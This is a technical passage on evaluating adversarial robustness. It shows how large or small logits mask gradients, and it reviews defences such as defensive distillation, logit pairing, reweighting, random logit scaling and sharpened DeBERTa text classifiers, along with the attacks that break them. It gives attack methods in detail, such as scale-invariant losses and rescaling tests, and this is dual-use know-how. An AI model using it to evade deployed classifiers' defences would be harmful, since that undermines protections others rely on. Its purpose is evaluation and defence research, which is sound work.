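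Papernot and McDaniel reported weaker results against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which could still evade the defence with κ between 2 and 2.5. An attacker can choose κ, so success in that range is enough. It also casts doubt on the attack's failures at smaller values. An adversarial image on which the target class leads by 2 also counts as a success for κ = 0, so if the attack works on an original image at κ = 2 but fails at κ = 0, the search has missed an adversarial example that exists. Alternatively, the attack may have ignored the outlier class when it computed the lead, which an attacker could easily correct.

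To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel transferred adversarial examples from other networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. These succeeded about as often as direct attacks, whereas transferred examples had succeeded much more often than direct attacks against the original method. This is better evidence against gradient masking than the original method had, but both kinds of attack may have been weak.

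Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. It covered one dataset, and they ran the two slower attacks on fewer images. Chen and colleagues noted in the same year that ten methods for detecting adversarial examples had failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is a reason to be cautious about a defence that relies on an outlier class. There seems to be no published independent test of the extended method.

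## Testing a model so that the scale of its logits does not matter

Defensive distillation looked robust because the early attacks depended on the size of the logits. An evaluator can check any classifier for the same problem in five steps:

1. Record each test image's logit margin, and count the images whose input gradient is exactly zero.
2. Run the same attack with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and compare the results.
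3. Attack with a loss that still gives a useful gradient when the logits are large.
4. Add a minimum-distance attack, an attack that uses no gradients, and adversarial examples made on another network.
5. Allow changes of unlimited size, and check that robust accuracy falls to zero.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack limited to a stated size of change.

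### Logit margins and zero gradients

The evaluator first computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, using the same arithmetic as the attack. This takes one forward and one backward pass per image. If every entry of the gradient is zero, a gradient attack can't leave its starting point. A few zero entries are harmless, since a pixel may feed only into ReLU units that are switched off. Even if the gradient isn't zero, rounding may have distorted it if the logit margin is above about 17, for two classes in 32-bit arithmetic.

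Gradients can be zero even without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The task is easy, and their neural networks classified at least 99.9% of the validation images correctly. They ran projected gradient descent on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. In a 20-layer residual network, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. In a network with three convolutional layers, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

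Mahmood and colleagues found the cause by recomputing the last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and the computer stored the smaller probability as zero. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6, so the smaller probability was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero. To their knowledge, nobody had previously reported gradient masking in classifiers without a defence.

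The evaluator should repeat the count during the attack. Starting from a random point can move an image to where the gradient is nonzero, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients can still occur after the first step.

### Dividing the logits

Dividing the logits does not change the model's decisions, so the true robust accuracy is the same for every divisor. If the measured accuracy changes while the images, perturbation limit, number of steps and random seed stay the same, the change comes from the attack.

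Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects an attack, using a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained in 2019. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy, changing each pixel by at most 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the estimate of robustness much more accurate.

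In their other measurements, the network classified 81.30% of the test images correctly. An improved version of projected gradient descent, using the cross-entropy and the original logits, reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their evaluation had largely avoided the problem.

Croce and Hein also tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step). With five random restarts, all six versions gave 78.94%, although the largest step was 20 times the smallest. Step size normally affects the result, so this agreement is another sign that the gradients are zero.

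Dividing the logits by too large a number can also weaken an attack. When Xu and colleagues multiplied a robustly trained network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, its accuracy under projected gradient descent changed markedly. Very small logits make the softmax probabilities nearly equal. The cross-entropy gradient then gives every wrong class about the same weight, so the attack moves towards the average of the wrong classes instead of the one with the nearest boundary. Some variation between divisors is normal even for a network with ordinary logits, but a large fall in robust accuracy between the original logits and a divisor of 10 or 100 indicates masking.

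An adversarial example found with any divisor also fools the original network, so the evaluator should count an image as robust only if the attack fails with every divisor. The range of divisors must suit the margins from the first step. Ideal distillation at T = 100 would give the earlier image of a 7 a margin of 950, which dividing by 1,000 reduces to 0.95. A network with margins in the hundreds of thousands would need larger divisors.

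### Choosing the loss

Dividing by a fixed number treats every image alike, although logit margins vary from image to image and change during an attack. A better loss can adjust for this automatically. Let y be the correct class, and let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the four highest logits in descending order. The attacker tries to increase one of these losses:

- Cross-entropy: −log p_y
- Carlini and Wagner's difference: max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes
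- Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): (max zᵢ − z_y) / (s₁ − s₃)
- MIFPE: the cross-entropy of the logits z / Δ, where Δ = s₁ − s₂
- T-MIFPE: the cross-entropy of the logits t\* · z / Δ, with t\* recomputed at each step

Adding the same number to every logit changes none of these values. They differ in how they respond to multiplication. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 4, 1 and −1, and the first class is correct. Then

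DLR = (1 − 4) / (4 − (−1)) = −3/5 = −0.6

Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 400, 100 and −100, and

DLR = (100 − 400) / (400 − (−100)) = −300/500 = −0.6

The table compares all five losses on the same two sets of logits.

| Loss | Logits 4, 1, −1 | Logits 400, 100, −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.055 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹, stored as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Carlini and Wagner's difference | −3 | −300 |
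| DLR | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| MIFPE | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| T-MIFPE | 0.365 | 0.365 |

Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits grows with the logits, so it isn't scale-invariant. But scaling up the logits only lengthens its gradient, without changing the gradient's direction. Projected gradient descent usually takes steps based only on the gradient's signs or direction, so it makes the same changes at either scale. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would need a different step size. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient.

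Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that it does not change when a constant is added to every logit or when every logit is multiplied by a positive constant. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. Its denominator makes the attack favour images whose second-highest logit is close to the highest and well above the third.

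DLR can have a weakness when the second and third logits are almost equal. With logits of 4, 1 and 0.9, the derivative of DLR is −0.01 for the correct class, 0.32 for the second class and −0.31 for the third. The attack therefore lowers the third logit about as strongly as it raises the second, and hardly lowers the correct class's logit.

DLR needs at least three classes because it uses s₃. Replacing s₃ with s₂ in a two-class problem would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, with no gradient. Any two-class loss has the same problem if it stays unchanged when both logits are shifted by the same constant or multiplied by a positive constant, because its value can then depend only on which logit is larger. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator for their ballot classifiers, which turns DLR into Carlini and Wagner's difference. The attack worked with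 this loss, although it is not scale-invariant.

The targeted form, for a target class t, is

(zₜ − z_y) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2)

The targeted loss needs at least four classes. With the original denominator, s₁ − s₃, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class had the highest logit and the target had the third-highest.

Yu and Xu introduced MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by Δ, the gap between the two highest, so that the gap becomes exactly 1, far below the level at which rounding matters. MIFPE treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the gradient would be zero because the rescaled gap is always 1. The two-class loss is 0.313 for every correctly classified image, so its value doesn't indicate how close the image is to the boundary.

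Setting the gap to 1 was an empirical choice. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a gap t\* that minimises an upper bound on the relative rounding error. While an untargeted attack hasn't yet succeeded, this means choosing the t that maximises

(t / Δ) · (1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the highest softmax probability after rescaling. This quantity is the weight that the loss gradient gives to closing the gap between the two highest logits, so a larger weight makes a rounding error of a given size matter less. With two classes, the best t satisfies t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives about 1.28. The weight there is less than 4% larger than at t = 1, so T-MIFPE can't be expected to improve much on MIFPE in that case. In the three-class example, t\* is 1.19.

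Xu and colleagues proposed another scale-invariant attack, which replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the last layer's input and the class's weight vector. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the cosines. But the cosines leave out the offsets and the lengths of the weight vectors, so the class with the highest cosine may not be the class the network predicts.

### How the losses compare in practice

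Croce and Hein tested three losses on 43 networks from papers on defences against L∞ changes. They used Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls. Average robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's difference and 48.53% with DLR.

Three networks, including the one from Atzmon and colleagues, account for nearly two-thirds of the 5.5-point gap between the two averages. On one of them, the cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 85.58%, while DLR reduced it to less than 1%. On other networks, the cross-entropy sometimes worked better. For example, it reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.56%, compared with 46.03% for DLR. Yu and colleagues note that DLR and Carlini and Wagner's difference ignore some of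 the logits, which could weaken them.

Carlini and Wagner's difference sometimes failed badly too. On one network, its best result across all versions of the attack left accuracy at 56.71%, while DLR lowered it to 35.15%. Carlini and Wagner's difference never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

Yu and colleagues compared all five losses in 2025, using projected gradient descent with momentum and 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for four of their CIFAR-10 networks when each pixel can change by up to about 0.031. MMA training tries to increase the input margin directly. The last column shows the lowest accuracy from AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that uses at least 4,900 steps.

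| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues' network | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Large adversarially trained network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Small adversarially trained network | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Network with MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

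On the first three networks, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack with about a fiftieth of the steps. It never improved on MIFPE by more than 0.2 points, and it was slightly worse on two ImageNet networks. MIFPE is simpler and would have led to almost the same conclusions.

The network trained with MMA is an exception. T-MIFPE left it with a robust accuracy of 47.05%, 7.3 points higher than AutoAttack did, and on MNIST the gap for MMA training was 3.4 points. Numerically accurate gradients can still lead to a local optimum, so other attacks are still needed after correcting for the scale of the logits.

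### Adding different kinds of attack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune an attack for each defence. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
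- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients. It may query the network 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. For all but one of 49 networks without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8 of them.

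Any single component attack can fail. On a network that used a discontinuous unit instead of ReLUs, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.67% and Square Attack left it at 47.99%.

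The minimum-distance attack also gives an upper bound on each image's input margin, which an evaluator can compare with the logit margin, instead of a pass or a fail at one perturbation size. The tightness of this bound depends on the attack. For changes measured in L0 and L1, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a minimum-distance attack that succeeded on nearly every image, while JSMA and another older attack often failed on defended networks. Some of the changes it found were ten to a hundred times smaller than those found by the older attacks.

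*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends gradient-free attacks mainly as a test for gradient masking. If gradients are not masked, only the gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images. Some gradient-free attacks estimate slopes from small changes in the network's confidence, so they fail if the confidence rounds to exactly 1. Giving these attacks the logits solves this problem, as does using an attack that needs only the predicted class, such as the Boundary Attack that Brendel and colleagues ran on distilled networks.

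For the transfer test, Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a second network as similar as possible to the one being tested, and using adversarial examples that the second network misclassifies with high confidence. If the defence uses a high training temperature, the same architecture trained on the same data at T = 1 is a suitable second network. Transferred examples should succeed less often than direct attacks.

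The evaluator then has to combine the results image by image. Many papers instead report the result of the attack that did best on average. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows that this can be misleading. If ten attacks each fool the network on a different tenth of the images, the best single attack leaves a robust accuracy of 90%, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on every image. In Croce and Hein's tests, the strongest single attack on one network left a robust accuracy of 31.19%, and the combination of four left 29.35%.

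AutoAttack has become the usual benchmark. Yu and colleagues called it the de facto standard in 2025, and RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses it. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Carlini and colleagues say that running existing attacks with their default settings is never sufficient, because a new defence may interfere with them in unexpected ways. The evaluator should work out why the defence might stop each attack and adapt the attack to get around that. Some adaptation is unavoidable for problems with two or three classes, because targeted DLR isn't defined for them.

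### Unlimited changes and other signs of masking

An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace a correctly classified image with one that the network assigns to another class. Robust accuracy must therefore be zero if the network predicts at least two classes. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ limit of 1 allows any such change.

Another check is to set the limit to 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to a single class, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can be at most 10%.

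The ballot classifiers clearly failed this test. Mahmood and colleagues attacked them with Auto-PGD, using either cross-entropy or the logit difference in DLR's numerator as the loss. The table shows the robust accuracy of two networks as the limit on the change per pixel increases. The second network, VGG-16, has 16 layers and was also trained on artificial marks that were hard to classify.

| Network and loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
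|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Residual network, logit difference | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, logit difference | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, yet the cross-entropy attack never fooled the residual network. On VGG-16, it succeeded on every image at 64/255 but failed on 45.3% of them at 255/255. An ideal attack could not do worse at the higher limit, because every change allowed at 64/255 is also allowed at 255/255. When the attack used the logit difference instead of cross-entropy, robust accuracy fell to zero on both networks.

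The residual network had both large logits and some apparent robustness, withstanding the better attack on 92.1% of images even at 32/255. But when Mahmood and colleagues included the artificial marks in its training, the logit-difference attack succeeded on every image at just 4/255. The cross-entropy attack would have given a robust accuracy of 16.8% at that limit and, absurdly, 64.7% at the larger limit of 16/255.

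Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of masked gradients:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points near an image, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
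- Raising the limit on the size of the change doesn't raise the success rate.

They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits stated in each defence's paper. Besides numerical instability, the causes of masked gradients they describe include random changes to the input and operations that have no derivative, so dividing the logits wouldn't have exposed all of these defences.

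Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not identify every case of masking. One of the two defences that didn't rely on masking was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, whose original evaluation had already included all of these tests. Their CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of about 47%. AutoAttack later lowered this to 44.04%, a drop of about 3 points, compared with drops of more than 30 points for some of the networks that Croce and Hein tested.

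## Later defences that relied on the size of the logits

Several defences published since 2018 have repeated the error of defensive distillation in less obvious ways. Some made the logits smaller instead of larger, and others changed only the training procedure. In some cases the gradients never fell to zero, so counting zero gradients wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

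Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the logits to the training loss. They tried three versions:

- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared difference between the logits of an image and those of an adversarial example made from it.
- Clean logit pairing penalises the squared difference between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes.
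- Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits themselves.

Clean pairing was meant only as a control, and its apparent success surprised the researchers. Rewarding a network for giving similar logits to a 3 and a 7 seems an odd way to make it robust. They suspected that clean pairing worked by making the logits smaller, so they tried squeezing as a more direct way to shrink them. Shrinking the logits lowers all three penalties. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 divides the squared differences by 100 without changing any decision, although the cross-entropy loss favours larger logits.

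On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, a network with adversarial pairing classified 27.9% of images correctly under targeted attacks, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. These attacks used at most 10 steps. On MNIST, a network with squeezing classified 86.4% of images correctly under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.3. It was trained on images with added random noise and no adversarial examples, and the noise alone accounted for about 25%.

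In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) broke the ImageNet defence with a longer attack, running projected gradient descent on the released network for up to 1,000 steps. The network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told them that the published figures came from different, unreleased networks. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that pairing sometimes made it bumpier. Attacks needed more steps to converge, but with perturbations of up to 16/255 they succeeded about as often as on an undefended network.

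Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods, mostly on networks they had trained themselves. They varied the step size and the number of steps, and restarted the attack from many random points. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3. The small steps are 0.01 and the large ones are about 0.2.

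| Training | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The attack on the squeezed network needed so many starts because the loss had many local maxima, where gradient ascent gets stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. An attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image did no better from a single start, leaving the network with 54.1% accuracy, so a gradient-free attack can miss this kind of masking too. Mosbach and colleagues varied the steps and starting points but not the scale of the logits, which leaves it unclear how much the small logits hindered the attack.

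Adversarial pairing kept some robustness on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 16/255, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for a network trained on equal parts ordinary and adversarial images. Squeezing kept 1.7% accuracy, and clean pairing kept none. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of smaller photographs, adding pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 16.5%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure whether even these gains were real, since a more distorted loss surface could also produce them.

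### Reweighting the training loss

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training gives a training image more weight in the loss if fewer steps of projected gradient descent are needed to make the network misclassify it. The number of steps is a rough measure of the image's distance to the decision boundary, so the method focuses training on the images that seem most vulnerable, without changing the logits directly.

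Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained such a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with its logits multiplied by constants from 0.01 to 100. The attack was most effective at a factor of 10. The table shows robust accuracy with the original logits, as reported in the defences' own papers, and with the logits multiplied by 10. Each pixel could change by up to 0.031. The stronger attack uses 40 steps and five random starts.

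| Training | 20 steps, original logits | 20 steps, logits × 10 | Stronger attack, original logits | Stronger attack, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

With the original logits, reweighting appeared 7 points better than standard adversarial training under the 20-step attack. When each network is attacked at the logit scale that is more effective against it, reweighting is about 3 points worse. Hitaj and colleagues noted that reweighting still left the network with considerable robustness. Running the attack for 200 steps with the original logits hardly lowered the network's accuracy, so adding steps, which had broken logit pairing, didn't work here.

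Hitaj and colleagues attributed the improvement to stronger gradients, but a more likely explanation is that the network's logits were too small. Projected gradient descent uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient that is merely small doesn't weaken it, and multiplying logits that are already large would make the gradient vanish. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0.5, its closest rival 0.4 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then gets only 16% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient, and most of the rest goes to classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 87%. Reweighting could well have produced small logits, because it does little to widen the gaps on images the network already classifies safely.

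Dividing the logits, which works against defensive distillation, would not have given the most effective scale for this network, so a rescaling test should include factors both above and below 1. Hitaj and colleagues had not yet tried the DLR loss, which is scale-invariant and would have made the search for a factor unnecessary.

### Sharpened probabilities in text classifiers

Text classifiers can give the same false appearance of robustness, even though an attacker can't follow a gradient from one word to another in small steps. Most attacks on text instead try replacing words or characters, measure how each replacement changes the probability of the correct class, and keep those that lower it most. If the probability hardly changes, the attacker can't tell a promising replacement from a useless one.

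Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect on purpose in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model they trained to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. After training, they divided its logits by a temperature far below 1. This left every prediction unchanged, so accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but it raised the average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%.

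With two classes, a confidence of 97% corresponds to a logit gap of about 3.5. Suppose replacing one word narrows the gap to 2. At T = 1, the confidence falls to 88%, so the attacker knows the replacement helps. At T = 0.01, the effective gap falls from 350 to 200, and the computer rounds both probabilities to 1.

Raina and colleagues ran four attacks. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) replace words, while DeepWordBug changes individual characters. The table shows the percentage of reviews still classified correctly after each attack. "Normalised" refers to a change in training described below.

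| Attack | Ordinary model | Sharpened | Sharpened, recalibrated for attack | Normalised | Normalised, recalibrated for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39 | 37.71 | 31.39 | 33.71 | 32.40 |
| TextFooler | 17.82 | 54.35 | 17.82 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 59.29 | 20.45 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 65.60 | 21.64 | 59.10 | 21.11 |

Sharpening nearly tripled accuracy under PWWS. Four established forms of adversarial training for text reached only 23.5% to 26.7% under the same attack, so sharpening appeared to work far better than methods designed to improve robustness, even though it changed no predictions. The effect also appeared in two other language models, RoBERTa and BERT, and on other datasets. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics, sharpening raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.25% to 88.21%.

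To remove the illusion of robustness, Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that minimised the cross-entropy on a labelled validation set, as in ordinary calibration. They ran the attacks on the recalibrated model and then gave the resulting texts to the sharpened model, which predicts the same class as the recalibrated one for any input. Accuracy under PWWS fell back to 20.45%, almost exactly where it had started.

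#### Sharpening by accident

Raina and colleagues first noticed the overconfidence while testing a form of adversarial training based on a method from computer vision. The method seemed to work well, with an accuracy of 61.07% under the PWWS attack, but the model's average confidence was 99.97%. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to length 1 before every update. When they left out normalisation, or shortened only unusually long gradients, the confidence returned to about 97%.

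Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, raised accuracy under PWWS to 53.03%, but recalibration brought it down to 21.36%. The overconfidence probably arises because the gradient is normally tiny when the model already classifies a batch of reviews well. Normalisation makes that gradient as long as any other, so training keeps widening logit gaps that are already wide. A developer could cause this without directly adjusting the temperature or the logits, and would see only a better robustness score.

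#### Choosing the temperature for the attack

Raina and colleagues also made the film-review model extremely underconfident by dividing its logits by a very large temperature, which brought its average confidence to 50.00007%. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack rose only to 25.17%, but the same treatment raised accuracy on AG News from 42.25% to 70.79%.

Calibration didn't help against the underconfident film-review model, whose accuracy under PWWS stayed at 27.58%. Raina and colleagues suggested that their optimiser had trouble finding the right temperature because it lay in the narrow range between 0 and 1. They then searched directly for the temperature at which an attack on the validation set lowered accuracy the most, and this reduced accuracy to 20.86%. The direct search is slower and, if the model runs behind an online service, requires many suspicious-looking queries, whereas calibration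 needs only the model's scores on ordinary texts. They recommend calibration as the minimum for any robustness evaluation.

Texts that fooled the ordinary model lowered the accuracy of a model trained with gradient normalisation, but less than adjusting the temperature did.

### Training at a high temperature without distillation

Raina and colleagues also claimed that training at a high temperature can produce some real robustness. They trained DeBERTa at T = 200, without a teacher network or soft labels, and recalibrated it before every attack. They used gradient normalisation throughout because it limited the loss of ordinary accuracy.

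Compared with training at T = 1, accuracy rose from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS, from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler, and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. The gain under BAE was smaller, from 32.40% to 35.83%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 1 point, to 87.55%. The higher temperature also raised an adversarially trained model's accuracy under PWWS from 25.20% to 31.46%.

The comparison is less clear for three other training methods, because the figures Raina and colleagues list for T = 1 with gradient normalisation are identical to those they list elsewhere for the same methods without it. The gains at T = 200 may therefore reflect both the higher temperature and the normalisation.

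In their main explanation, Raina and colleagues repeat the confusion between a logit gap and a distance. They argue that a high temperature forces the logits of different classes further apart, which increases the distance to the boundary "in the logit space" and makes an attack harder. But if training only multiplied the logits by 200, the same replacements would still change the prediction, and recalibration would remove the whole gain. Any real improvement must therefore come from a change in what the model learned. They suggest that a high temperature may also flatten the loss and improve generalisation, and leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

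Their evidence is better than the original evidence for defensive distillation, because the gain remained after recalibration. A real gain would also fit the results on CIFAR-10, where distillation at high temperatures moved the decision boundary modestly further from the images. However, using one temperature for the whole dataset may leave individual reviews with gaps too large for the attack to work properly. Testing with an attack that sees only the predicted class would settle whether some of the gain is still an illusion. Even if all of it is real, PWWS fooled the model on nearly two-thirds of the reviews it would otherwise have classified correctly.

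*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training image classifiers at elevated temperatures makes them more robust to common image corruptions and to untargeted gradient attacks such as projected gradient descent. It also suggests that a higher temperature can help adversarial training.

The result for corruptions doesn't depend on an attacker's gradients, so large logits can't create it. But large logits do disable untargeted attacks on the cross-entropy, so better accuracy against those attacks is evidence of robustness only if it persists when the attacker rescales the logits or uses a scale-invariant loss.

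Defensive distillation still has supporters. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (Sen, Sen and Chatterjee, 2023) proposes a modified version to protect ImageNet classifiers from the fast gradient sign method. The original distilled networks also withstood that attack but remained vulnerable to others, so resistance to it doesn't show that a new version has fixed the problem.

### Rescaling the logits at random

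*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) deliberately uses the size of the logits to defend against a restricted kind of attacker. Each time the model answers a query, the defence multiplies all of its logits by a random positive number m, drawn from a uniform distribution, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same and the model needs no retraining.

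The attacker in their threat model sees only the rescaled logits, not the network's weights or gradients. The attacker knows how the defence works but not the value of m, and may send up to 10,000 queries per image, including repeats. Many attacks of this type make a small change, check whether it narrowed the gap between the top two scores, and keep it if it did. Under the defence, the gap may grow or shrink just because m has changed.

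The defence worked against existing attacks of this kind. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, Square Attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against an undefended 18-layer network, but on only 43.05% when the network was defended with m between 0.5 and 1,000. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 48.52%. NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the scores, still succeeded on 73.03% of the CIFAR-10 images.

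Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who sends each image several times and averages the scores. With 10 queries per step, Square Attack succeeded on 43% to 55% of images, depending on the range of m. With 100 queries per step, it succeeded on 72% to 74%. Three other defences that add randomness to the input, the network's internal features or the logits did worse in that test, with attack success rates of about 84%.

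Averaging uses more queries than necessary to remove a factor that all the logits in one answer share. The DLR loss cancels m completely, so an attacker who uses it can measure progress with a single query per image. An attacker who receives probabilities can do the same with their logarithms, provided the probabilities haven't rounded to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues don't report testing this attack, so their success rates may be considerably lower than what an informed attacker could achieve within the same threat model.

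Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence doesn't stop attackers who use only the predicted class, but they point out that such attacks typically need thousands of queries, while the best attacks that use scores need only dozens. The defence also has no effect on adversarial examples made on another network, or on an attacker who has the weights and can leave out the random factor.

Dashtbani and colleagues also found that doubling the query limit from 5,000 to 10,000 raised Square Attack's success rate by only about 2 points, and took this as a sign of "genuine robustness against the attack". But the defence leaves the input margin of every image unchanged, so it can't make the classifier itself more robust. It can make an attack require more queries, which may be useful for an online service. It also makes the reported confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average difference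 between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points for the widest range of m.

The same paper breaks an earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which adjusts the logits in a predictable way. One version makes the attacker's loss rise and fall like a sine wave as the image approaches the decision boundary, so the attacker gets stuck in a dip. Dashtbani and colleagues modified Square Attack to reverse direction after several steps without progress. Its success rate rose from 45.80% to 81.42%, but it needed about 26 times as many queries on average.

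### Masking pixels during training

A defence from 2026 shows how much measured robustness can still depend on the attacker's loss. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tune an ordinary network on partly masked images. When the network misclassifies a training image or its confidence is below 0.2, they multiply each normalised pixel value by the normalised gradient of the loss at that pixel. They then blend the pixels with the largest products into random noise. They intended the method to test their theory of how inputs and gradients are related, not to be a complete defence.

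In a second experiment, they penalized the variance of the logits and added a term that compares the network's predictions for the masked image with those for a uniform image of the same average brightness. Multiplying all logits by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so the penalty discourages large logits.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. TRADES is an established form of adversarial training.

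| Network and training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18, masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
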